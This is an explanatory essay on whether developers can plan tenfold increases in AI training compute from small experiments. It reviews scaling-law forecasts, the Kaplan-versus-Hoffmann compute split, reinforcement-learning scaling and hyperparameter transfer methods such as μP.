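# Does each tenfold increase in AI training compute require new large-scale experiments?

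## The question and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text. For years, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have improved these models by training each generation with far more computing power than the last, often ten times as much or more. Each such increase means training at a scale the company has never tried. The company can draw on its know-how, which is whatever its staff, code and records let it reuse from earlier runs, but how much of that still applies at the new scale is an open question. The question is whether a developer can work out from small, cheap experiments how to train with ten times the compute, or must first pay for new large-scale experiments. The answer affects how much a new model costs and how likely a company with fewer chips is to keep up.

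### How developers train a model

A model is a fixed arrangement of calculations with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are more or less random before training. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model receives enormous amounts of text and guesses each next token (a word or a piece of one). After every batch of guesses, the training software nudges the parameters in the direction that would have improved those guesses. The loss is the average prediction error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems.

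Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A good estimate for pretraining is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For example, Beam, the first open-weight model from the start-up Reflection AI, uses 23.4 billion parameters for any one token and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the blog Inside Privacy's summary of the safety report. That is about thirty times as much, or one and a half orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, each whole-numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT before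 GPT-5 used about two orders of magnitude more compute than the last, but GPT-5 did not.

A training run's recipe is the full set of choices behind it, including the architecture (how the calculations connect), the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters), the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and the hyperparameters (settings that people choose before training starts). The best-known hyperparameter is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. A rate that is too high can make the loss shoot up and never recover, while one that is too low wastes compute. The best rate also changes with scale. In the formula that Reflection used, training on ten times as much data roughly halves the best peak learning rate, other things equal.

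The final training run produces the model a developer releases. Before it, developers test choices in smaller trial runs, which Epoch AI notes are often called "derisking runs". *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, describes small-scale experiments as "ubiquitous". It gives the example of a developer who trains small models on different blends of data sources, works out the best blend, and trains the large model on it. The paper also warns that on some tests, models score no better than chance until their training compute is large, so small trials cannot rank the options on those tests.

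### Hassabis's version of the claim

In the February 2024 interview *Demis Hassabis*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the head of Google DeepMind why, if scaling works, the company didn't make its next Gemini model ten times bigger straight away. Hassabis began with obstacles that have little to do with knowing the training recipe, such as how much compute fits into one data centre and how to spread a run across several.

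Hassabis said that a developer cannot simply repeat a recipe at each new scale but has to adjust it, which is "a bit of an art form". Because predictions that reach several orders of magnitude ahead sometimes fail, developers often need data points in between to correct the hyperparameters "so that the scaling law continues to be true". (A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute.) Hassabis estimated that one order of magnitude is probably about the most to attempt from one generation to the next.

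Patel objected that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from far smaller runs. Hassabis agreed that developers can often predict the loss, but said that the abilities they care about, such as mathematics, do not always follow it. He later made the stronger point that some new ideas fail at toy scale but work at a larger one, and that these are the more valuable ones. Finding them takes a lot of compute.

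Hassabis has watched such runs from the inside, so his testimony deserves weight. But it is nearly three years old, contains no figures and gives no example of an extrapolation that failed. He also had a reason to like the conclusion, since Google expected to have more compute than any other lab that year. OpenAI's hundredfold steps look like a counterexample to the limit of one order of magnitude, though perhaps a weak one. OpenAI also trained models between the whole-numbered generations, so a hundredfold step may have been two tenfold ones.

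### Three positions

Hassabis's remarks run together several claims that can come apart. It helps to give the possible positions names.

On the small-runs view, small experiments plus existing know-how are enough. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case for this view in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They blame the poor reputation of small experiments on sloppy tuning. Small models are very sensitive to their hyperparameters. The researchers found no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. This sensitivity fades as models grow. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best achievable loss, and at 134 million parameters 28.1% did. So a researcher should do the hard tuning on small models, where it takes less compute, and then do what they call "the easy part",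 applying the best settings to larger models.

But their largest test model had 268 million parameters, and Beam uses nearly ninety times as many per token. Their forecasts held from 34 million parameters up to that size. That range covers about one order of magnitude in model size and, because the data grew with the model, nearly two in compute. Beyond it, estimates from different samples of runs diverged widely. Lourie and colleagues also restrict the method to changes in the model, because equal loss no longer implies equal ability when the data changes. That is a large exception, since much of a developer's work is choosing data.

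The ladder view holds that know-how carries over to larger models but needs checking at sizes in between. Reflection took this approach with Beam, testing every change to the pretraining recipe on a series of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, below the target of 23 billion. At each size it measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new recipe's loss, divided by the compute the new recipe used. Reflection accepted a change if the gain showed up reliably across sizes without harming stability or test results, and it treated differences under 5% as noise. Periodically, it bundled many proposals and trained the next-largest model with all of them. If the loss matched the projection, the bundle became the new baseline. Beam's final pretrained model performed as predicted.

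Reflection also found "little signal" in models below half a billion active parameters, and all the models in Lourie and colleagues' study are smaller than that. Lourie and colleagues would presumably answer that Reflection's smallest models needed more tuning, but nobody has run the comparison that would settle the question. Beam is also limited as evidence for the ladder view because, although its size was new to Reflection, other companies had already trained with thirty times the compute. A ladder that works at a scale others have already passed may work less well at the frontier.

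On the relearning view, much of what a developer knows stops holding at a larger scale, and the developer has to learn it again there. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* distinguishes improvements whose compute-equivalent gain is the same at every scale from those whose gain grows with scale. If the gain is always 2, a single test at any scale is enough to measure it. If the gain is 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25, a small test would greatly underestimate its value at large scale, and only tests at many scales would show how it grows. A developer doesn't know beforehand which kind of improvement it has. Gains can also shrink with scale, in which case a small test overestimates them. Small tests can also miss faults. Reflection reports that the mechanism in Beam's architecture that sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network can become unstable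 at large scale, particularly late in training, and a short run of a small model may never show this instability.

Hassabis's remarks about hyperparameters and intermediate data points fit the ladder view. His remark about ideas that only work at larger scale is closer to the relearning view.

### What trial runs cost

The difference in cost between these views depends on how large the trials have to be. If the final training run costs C and each trial uses 1/x of its compute, then n trials cost nC/x. Twenty trials add 2% to the cost of the final run if each uses a thousandth of its compute, 20% if each uses a hundredth, and 200% if each uses a tenth.

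Size here means compute, which grows faster than the number of parameters. A developer that doubles a model's parameters normally about doubles its data too, so compute goes up fourfold. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 1,024 runs at 34 million. By the same reasoning, if Reflection kept the ratio of data to parameters the same throughout Beam's ladder, one run at 6 billion parameters took about a fifteenth of the final run's compute, and one at half a billion took about a two-thousandth. Fifteen separate tests at 6 billion, the top rung, would have taken about as much compute as the final run. This explains much of the bundling. Testing fifty proposals separately at a thousandth of the final size, followed by one bundled run at a tenth, takes 15% of the final run's compute, while fifty separate runs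 at a tenth take 500%. However, when a bundle disappoints, the developer still has to find out which proposal is responsible.

The more important difference appears over several generations. Suppose that final runs cost 10 million dollars, then 100 million, then a billion, and that each needs twenty trials (the sums are invented, for illustration):

| Size of each trial | Before a $10 million run | Before a $100 million run | Before a $1 billion run |
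|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $100,000 | $2 million (20%) | $2 million (2%) | $2 million (0.2%) |
| 1/100 of the final run | $2 million (20%) | $20 million (20%) | $200 million (20%) |
| 1/10 of the final run | $20 million (200%) | $200 million (200%) | $2 billion (200%) |

If experiments keep a constant share, they need ten times the money at every tenfold step. Only trials of fixed size become negligible as final runs grow. Cheaper chips soften the increase in dollars without changing the shares. In practice the shares are probably somewhat higher than n/x, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point to failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs.

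Large trials can be worthwhile without being required. A developer may run them because the next final run would otherwise go wrong, or because it hopes to find a better recipe. If the only aim is to avoid a failed run, trials that use 20% as much compute as the final run are worthwhile only if they lower the chance of wasting that run by at least 20 percentage points. If the aim is a better recipe, the same trials break even with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. Such a recipe reaches the old recipe's loss with 80% of the compute, which saves as much as the trials used. Any larger gain is a net saving, even if the old recipe would have scaled well. Trials that use twice as much compute as the final run can't save that much on a single run, but they make sense if the developer wants a better model for its money or will use the recipe many times.

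### What each position predicts

If the small-runs view is right, spending on trials can stay nearly flat while final runs grow, so the trials' share of spending shrinks. On the ladder view, that share holds roughly steady. On the relearning view, it holds steady or rises, and the money goes into the largest trials because they provide the new information. Total budgets are weak evidence for deciding between these views. R&D compute, meaning all the compute a company uses to develop models, also covers synthetic data, basic research and models it never releases. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies they examined, but a company that ran ten thousand tiny experiments would show the same pattern as one that ran ten huge ones. The sizes of the trials would be far better evidence than their total cost, but companies rarely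 publish them.

Failed runs are more informative, at least in principle. If small runs suffice, a large run should fail mainly because of accidents such as software bugs or broken hardware, and seldom because of the recipe. If the ladder view is right, failures should cluster where a developer skipped rungs. If the relearning view is right, developers should still meet unpleasant surprises after careful checks at a tenth of the size. This evidence is hard to use because companies write technical reports about models that worked, as with Beam, and usually leave abandoned runs unreported. Published reports therefore make scaling look smoother than it is.

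The views also differ on how quickly companies behind the frontier can catch up. On the small-runs view, a follower needs chips, published methods and competent staff, and should close the gap about as fast as it can buy compute. On the ladder view, it also needs time and money for the intermediate rungs. On the relearning view, the follower's pace depends on how easily lessons spread between companies. Some lessons fit in a sentence ("this architecture keeps improving at 10^26 FLOP"), and a competitor who hears one can skip the experiments behind it. Denain and Wu accordingly predict that a company behind the frontier should be able to put a larger part of its R&D compute into final runs. Other lessons are contained in a company's code and in the habits of the people who watch its runs, and these spread slowly, or when staff change jobs.

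However, a fast follower does not prove that training knowledge carries over to larger scales with little new experimentation. It may have used distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not by the full factor of ten that separates many such companies from the leaders. A company that catches up this way has copied the results of someone else's experiments without learning how to train at that scale. Distillation also requires a stronger model to exist already, so a developer at the frontier has to work out how to train at the next scale itself.

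## Predicting a large run's results from small ones

The cheapest way to learn about a run at a new scale is to train small models with the same recipe and extrapolate using scaling laws, the fitted formulas that Hassabis mentioned. Published forecasts of loss have been more accurate than his remarks would suggest, but forecasts of abilities have been less reliable. An accurate forecast for one recipe also doesn't show whether another recipe would have been better.

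### Fitting and extending the curve

The most common form of the law is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. The second term is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the reducible loss.

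*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of open-weight models, shows how developers collect the points for such a curve. Meta chose compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and trained models of several sizes at each, giving larger models less text so that every run at a given budget used the same compute. At each budget, a plot of loss against model size is U-shaped, because a model can be too small to learn much from all that text or so large that it sees too little of it. The bottom of the U is the lowest loss the recipe can reach at that budget. To forecast a larger run, a researcher finds the values of E, A and α that bring the curve closest to these lowest points, then reads the predicted loss off the curve at a larger C.

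A small error in α causes larger forecasting errors the further the curve is extrapolated. Suppose the true exponent is 0.050, the fit gives 0.048, and the two curves meet at the largest trial run. A developer uses the fitted curve to estimate the compute needed to match the true loss of a run ten times larger. The estimate is 10^(0.050/0.048), or about 11 times the trial's compute, which is 10% too much. For a run 1,000 times larger, the estimate is about 1,330 times the trial's compute, which is about a third too much. The fitted curve's forecast of the reducible loss at 1,000 times the trial's compute is off by only 1.4%, so a forecast can look accurate on a plot of the loss and still lead to a large error in the compute budget.

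The floor is harder to estimate. Take two invented curves, 1.5 + 1.5·c^(−0.10) and 1.0 + 2.0·c^(−0.07), where c is compute as a multiple of the smallest trial. Across trials spanning a factor of 100 in compute, the curves differ by at most about 0.4%, which a handful of noisy runs may not reveal. At 10 times the largest trial's compute they differ by 0.8%, and at 1,000 times by about 4%. Even the 0.8% matters, because lowering the loss by that much on the first curve takes 28% more compute.

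Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem in *Small-Scale Experiments* when they compared two places to put a model's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a workable range. When they gave each design its own floor, the design that had done worse in their trials seemed to win at sizes larger than any they had trained, but when they assumed a common floor, it never caught up. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a procedure that searches for the highest loss forecast still compatible with the trial runs, which is useful to have alongside the best fit before a very expensive run.

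### Forecasts of the loss

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula above to models that used the same methods as GPT-4 and at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI used this fit to forecast the model's final loss on a body of its own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the forecast had "high accuracy" and shows a plot, but does not state the size of the error. It says it needed methods that behave predictably across sizes because extensive tuning is not feasible for runs this large.

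Meta used its curves to decide how large its biggest Llama 3 model should be. The largest trials used 10^22 FLOP and the final run used 3.8 × 10^25, 3,800 times as much. Extrapolating from the trials gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta chose 405 billion parameters. (The formula printed in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 0.29·C^0.53, gives only about 10.5 trillion tokens, so Meta presumably used more decimals than it printed.) Meta also found that the U-shaped curves flatten at larger budgets, so a slightly wrong size has little effect on performance.

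The best example of a forecast with a published error comes from Delphi, a series of models from the open research project Marin. Marin registered its forecast for the largest Delphi model in advance. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss, according to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation page of a smaller model in the series. The run used 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times as much as the largest trials behind the forecast. On the first invented curve above, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to a difference of about 6% in compute.

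How Marin fitted the curve mattered a great deal. *Meta Models* (2026) reanalyses the 81 small Delphi runs and the seven larger ones that Marin held back for testing. Marin's forecasts for those seven missed by 0.018 nats on average (the nat is a common unit of loss), while a standard fit to the same 81 runs missed by 0.149, eight times as much. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a smaller difference for runs from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. A power law fitted to 221 runs of up to 4 billion parameters missed the larger runs by 1.3%, while a formula that allows the curve to bend missed them by 0.8%.

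In 2026 Marin repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model, the same kind of design as Beam. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before the launch. The run achieved a lower loss, which is a better result but still a forecasting error. The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to particle-physics models of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP and tested it on five new models, up to 113 times larger, with a maximum error of 0.66%.

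All these forecasts extrapolate across much more than a tenfold increase in compute. A developer who takes a tenfold step and keeps the same recipe has an easier prediction to make than Marin did, especially since it can use its previous final run as the top point on the curve. This is good evidence that small runs are enough to predict a large run's loss.

The small trials still use compute. *Ambiguous Fits* lists seven compute budgets for the 81 small Delphi runs, from 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. If Marin spaced the budgets evenly on a logarithmic scale and spread the runs evenly over them, the trials together used about 8% as much compute as the big run. The same trials would use less than 0.1% as much compute as a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the forecast would then have to extend to a run a hundred times larger. A developer who wants to keep the big run at 300 times the compute of the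 largest trial has to make the trials ten times larger at every tenfold step.

### The Kaplan rule and its correction

The main public failure of extrapolation was a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded in 2020 that most of any increase in compute should go into model size, with the best number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, roughly as C^0.5.

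When compute grows tenfold, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the data 1.9 times larger, while Hoffmann's makes both 3.2 times larger. When compute grows a thousandfold, Kaplan's rule makes the model 155 times larger and the data 6.5 times larger, while Hoffmann's makes both 32 times larger. A developer who followed Kaplan's rule that far would have a model about five times too large, with a fifth of the data it needed. Several companies did favor model size over data, and Lourie and colleagues list GPT-3 among the early models that had too little training data as a result.

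They credit Porian and colleagues (2024) with finding the causes, all of which distort results from small models more than those from large ones. One cause was that Kaplan and colleagues measured model size without the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table can hold half of a small model's parameters. For example, a model with eight layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 25 million parameters in its layers and 26 million in the table. In a model with the same vocabulary but 64 layers and a width of 8,192, the table holds less than 1% of the parameters. The second model is about a thousand times larger than the first, but about two thousand times larger if the table is left out. Leaving it out therefore makes the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it does.

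Another cause was the warmup, the start of a run, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same length of warmup for every run. It took up much of the training time in short runs, so small models seemed to need more text than they did. The effect faded at larger budgets, which made the best division of compute seem to shift towards model size. The third cause was that some hyperparameters need different values at different scales, and the small models had the wrong ones.

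Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's rule, corrected these faults and got Hoffmann's rule instead, using only models with under a billion parameters. So careful small runs could have given the right rule in 2020. But nobody knew then which details needed care, and the error wasn't discovered until a study trained models of up to 16 billion parameters.

Lourie and colleagues find that the method of counting parameters hardly affects how well a law forecasts the loss. The two findings are compatible because, near the bottom of the U, the loss barely changes when the split between model size and data is somewhat off. A law can therefore forecast the loss well and still be wrong about the best split.

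A common shortcut makes this kind of error hard to detect. Many researchers train all their trial models with the same number of tokens per parameter, often about twenty. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that model size and data then increase together, so the fit can hardly separate their effects on the loss. The resulting law may predict the loss of larger models well at the same ratio, but it is unreliable at other ratios, such as Beam's of about a thousand tokens per active parameter.

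### From loss to abilities

Users care about what a model can do, which the loss measures only indirectly. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI's report shows the results for one group and states that the forecasts for the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Leaving out the hardest problems is understandable, since small models never solve them, but GPT-4's results on those problems would have revealed the most about what was new in it.

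Meta predicted its model's accuracy in two steps. It first used compute to predict the probability the model would give to the correct answers, which improves smoothly even while the model is still choosing wrong ones. Then it converted that probability into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions, the forecast was slightly too low. The second step also used Meta's older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than any of the trials, so the forecast didn't rely on small runs alone. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the open OLMo models, has a similar method based on a ladder of small models. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), such a ladder uses about 1% of the target's compute.

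Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse or showed no trend. Results also depended on the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's models improved steadily while another's rose and fell. On a different test, the better of two training datasets changed when the researchers measured loss on another body of text, so choosing data by comparing losses can mislead.

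The 39% probably understates the share of tests that can be predicted, because the paper counted a test as predictable only if scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, which ruled out S-shaped curves. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) fit the score directly to compute instead, with the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy corrected for guessing and C is compute. They trained 130 models and fitted the formula to those that used up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. They then predicted the scores of models up to 6.7 times larger on twelve tests, with an average error of 2 percentage points and a largest error of 5.6 points, on the school mathematics test GSM8K. These results are decent, but they cover less than one order of magnitude. The team also left out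 of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the formula can't predict an ability that the smaller models lack entirely.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way around that obstacle. They make a test easier by degrees, for instance by showing the model the first part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model influence each word of the answer. Small models that score near zero on the real test then get some problems right, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help. In the fitted formula, help and the logarithm of compute add together inside an S-shaped curve, so that a given amount of help is worth a fixed number of orders of magnitude. Setting the help to zero gives the forecast for the real test.

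This worked very well on the Delphi models. From runs of at most 10^20 FLOP, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the GSM8K score of the 10^23 FLOP model, which was 25.9%, to within 3 points. An ordinary curve missed by 13 points, and by 12 even when they added runs of up to 10^22 FLOP. In this case, measuring tiny models better helped far more than making the tr ​runs a hundred times larger. However, the large model already existed, and the researchers could compare several ways of improving the forecast. Nobody has yet registered a forecast of this kind before a frontier run.

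| Target and year | Largest trial | Distance to target | Quantity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 1/10,000 of the final run | 10,000× | Loss | No figure |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 1/1,000 of the final run | 1,000× | HumanEval | No figure |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 10^22 FLOP | 3,800× | ARC Challenge | Slightly too low, no figure |
| Apple's test models, 2025 | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Up to 6.7× | Twelve tests | 2 points on average |
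| Delphi, 2026 | 3 × 10^20 FLOP | About 300× | Loss | 0.2% |
| Delphi with hints, 2026 | 10^20 FLOP | 1,000× | GSM8K | Under 3 points |
| Particle-physics models, 2026 | 3 × 10^18 FLOP | Up to 113× | Loss | 0.66% at worst |

The longest extrapolations come from companies that did not state an error, and the forecasts with a stated error stop at 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. Hassabis said that long-range predictions sometimes fail, and the table may leave out such failures because companies seldom publish them. Marin's forecasts therefore deserve extra weight, since it committed to them before it knew the results.

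### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pretraining. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for successful attempts at problems, is younger and increasingly expensive. Khatri and colleagues made the first large study of its scaling in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), with more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They measured the share of held-out problems that a model solves, and fitted

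R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the share at the start, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness of the rise. They found that recipes differ in their ceilings, but that many of the details researchers argue about only change how fast a model approaches its ceiling.

In their main test, they predicted the final result of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its first half. The prediction held, but it extrapolated by only a factor of two, compared with 300 for Delphi, and the developer had already completed half the run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) therefore lists these curves among methods that use data from the run itself. Such a method helps a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it doesn't let them replace the run with a small one.

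Later work has added more evidence that gains are steady than that they can be forecast. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning recipe with long "log-linear" improvement, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the score. But the middle of an S-shaped curve also looks straight on a logarithmic scale, so even a long straight stretch doesn't show where the gains will level off. No public forecast for reinforcement learning compares with Marin's for pretraining.

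### A curve belongs to its recipe

All 88 Delphi runs followed a single recipe, and OpenAI's small models used the same methods as GPT-4. The approach depends on this consistency because, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out, a change in the data or optimization can change the curve itself. Developers make such changes in every generation to get a better model than the old recipe would produce. After each change they need new data points, and they can't determine from the old curve how large the new trials must be.

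A curve's prediction also depends on the run going to plan. Marin reused most of the recipe from its 8-billion-parameter model to train one with 32 billion. Most of it worked at the larger size, but the loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps, and the team had to find a fix during the run.

A correct forecast also does not show that the training recipe is good. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, its loss stayed close to the trend that Kaplan and colleagues had found in much smaller models. But by Hoffmann's later rule, the model was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

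## Carrying training settings from small models to large ones

A scaling law describes what happens when a recipe stays the same, but some settings, most importantly the learning rate, have to change as a model grows. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) tuned a 13-million-parameter version of the language model BERT and copied its settings unchanged to the 350-million-parameter version. Training diverged, meaning the loss shot up and did not recover.

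A developer could try several learning rates on the large model itself, but testing five at full length would take as much compute as five final runs. Hyperparameter transfer takes less compute because the developer tunes a small model, then uses a rule to convert its settings for the large one. If the rule is good enough, a tenfold increase in compute needs little new tuning.

### Why the best learning rate moves

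A model's width is how many numbers each layer passes to the next. Each unit in a hidden layer (one between the first and the last) multiplies every number it receives by a weight and sums the results. With Adam, the usual optimizer, each update changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the size of the error. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so their effects add up.

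Suppose the incoming numbers are about 1 in size and the learning rate is 0.001. At width 256, one update changes the sum by about 256 × 0.001, or 0.256. At width 4,096 it changes the sum by about 4.1, which is sixteen times as much and may make training unstable. To get the original change back, the developer has to divide the learning rate by 16, to 0.0000625. In general,

hidden-layer rate at width n = rate at the base width × (base width / n)

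The embedding table's learning rate can stay at 0.001 because the model looks up only one row of the table for each token and doesn't sum across the width.

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of such rules for all parts of a network. It also adjusts the size of the initial weights and one constant in the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to each other. Under μP, the best base rate stays about the same as the width grows. *Tensor Programs V* describes a small image classifier whose best base rate shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192 under the ordinary rules.

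Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an exact argument for the width rule in *μpscaling Small Models*. They replace each hidden unit with k identical copies and divide the weights between copied units by k so that the sums stay the same. If the hidden layers' learning rate also falls by a factor of k, with matching changes to a few other settings, the wide network computes exactly what the narrow one does after every update. A wide network made of copies is therefore no better than the narrow one. The argument shows that the rule is consistent, but not that the narrow network's best rate, scaled this way, is also best for a wide network starting from random weights.

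Larger models usually have more layers as well as greater width. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper model makes more additions. Extensions of μP therefore shrink each layer's contribution as depth increases. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) combine such a rule with two more, for batch size and training length, and call the result Complete(d)P.

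A larger batch averages over more text. Each update is then less noisy, and there are fewer updates for the same amount of data, so a higher rate works better. Under Complete(d)P, a batch four times as large doubles the rate. Longer training has the opposite effect. Noise in the updates builds up like a random walk, whose spread grows with the learning rate times the square root of the number of updates. Four times as many updates at half the rate give the same spread. The two rules combine into

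new rate = old rate × √(batch ratio / data ratio)

so the rate need not change at all if the batch grows as fast as the data.

### What the theory settles

μP comes from an analysis of networks whose width goes to infinity. Under the ordinary rules, some of the numbers inside such a network grow without bound. Under μP they stay finite and every layer keeps learning, so it makes sense to speak of the best learning rate for an infinitely wide network. For the simple case of linear networks, Hayou proved in 2025 that the best rate under μP does approach a limit.

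Knowing that the best learning rate settles as models get wider is of little help if it settles only at very large widths. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) works out how quickly it must settle for small-scale tuning to be worthwhile. Near the best rate, the loss curve is roughly a parabola, so the extra loss from a wrong rate grows with the square of the error. The paper calls transfer fast if this extra loss shrinks more quickly, as the small model gets wider, than the gap between that model's best loss and the loss at infinite width. It proves that transfer is fast exactly when it is useful, meaning that with a large enough compute budget, tuning a narrow model and then training a wide one beats doing all the tuning at a single width. If the loss gap shrinks as n^(−α) and the error in the best rate as n^(−β), where n is the small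 model's width, the condition is β > α/2. With α = 1, for example, making the small model four times as wide cuts the loss gap to a quarter, so the error in the rate has to fall by more than half.

μP does not guarantee that the best learning rate will stay the same as networks get wider. Ghosh and colleagues used μP to train two-layer networks on artificial data, and the best learning rate jumped at a width of 8,192. The rate that had worked best for narrower networks was clearly wrong for wider ones.

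Language models seem to behave better than that. Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that this is because most of the fall in the loss comes from changes to the weights in a few directions, which are almost the same at every width and largely determine the best learning rate. Extra width would then mainly help with the many smaller improvements. They found this pattern with Adam. With Muon, a newer optimizer that several recent models use, the improvement came from many more directions, so evidence about Adam may not carry over to Muon.

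### Tests across width and depth

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* carried settings from a 40-million-parameter model with a width of 256 to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a width of 4,096. The search on the small model used 7% as much compute as the large run. The resulting model beat OpenAI's own 6.7-billion-parameter model and roughly matched its 13-billion-parameter one. Not all of the improvement came from the settings, though. The new model used a different method of encoding token positions, which the team had meant to use in its own retrained baseline but left out by mistake. It also used higher numerical precision, because training kept diverging without it.

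Mlodozeniec and colleagues at Apple scaled width, depth, batch size and data together. They tuned a 50-million-parameter model on 1.6 billion tokens and applied the settings to a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens, which takes about 420 times the compute. The settings worked without further tuning.

The same experiment suggests that finely tuned settings may help less on large models than on small ones. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also gave each of 13 kinds of component its own settings. On the small model, a version with shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. On the large model, the factor was only 1.32. If the benefit kept shrinking at that pace, it would disappear after a little more than one further order of magnitude. However, two points are not enough to establish a trend, and the team does not know whether the benefit shrinks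 with scale or the transfer was imperfect.

Researchers can also use a rule for years before they know which part of it matters. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) listed four differences between μP and an ordinary set-up in which every layer's learning rate is inversely proportional to width. They tested all 16 combinations at widths from 128 to 2,048, with models of up to about a billion parameters. Nearly all of μP's advantage came from the embedding table's learning rate. This rate should stay constant, but in the ordinary set-up it fell sixteenfold over that range, which made training unstable. Keeping it constant made transfer about as reliable as under full μP.

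Developers can therefore fix one number rather than rebuild their code. But the same study also found a gap in the theory. The derivation of μP assumes that the number of updates stays fixed as the width grows, whereas in practice developers train larger models for longer. When Kalra and Barkeshli trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, transfer still worked well without weight decay (a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each update). With strong weight decay, errors in the learning rate no longer became less harmful as the models grew. Most developers use weight decay, and nobody has yet found the right way to scale it when larger models are trained for longer.

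### Training length is harder

The method for carrying settings across model widths is mathematically derived and usually works without any fitting. For training length, developers mostly fit a curve to their own runs and extend it, as they do with scaling laws for the loss.

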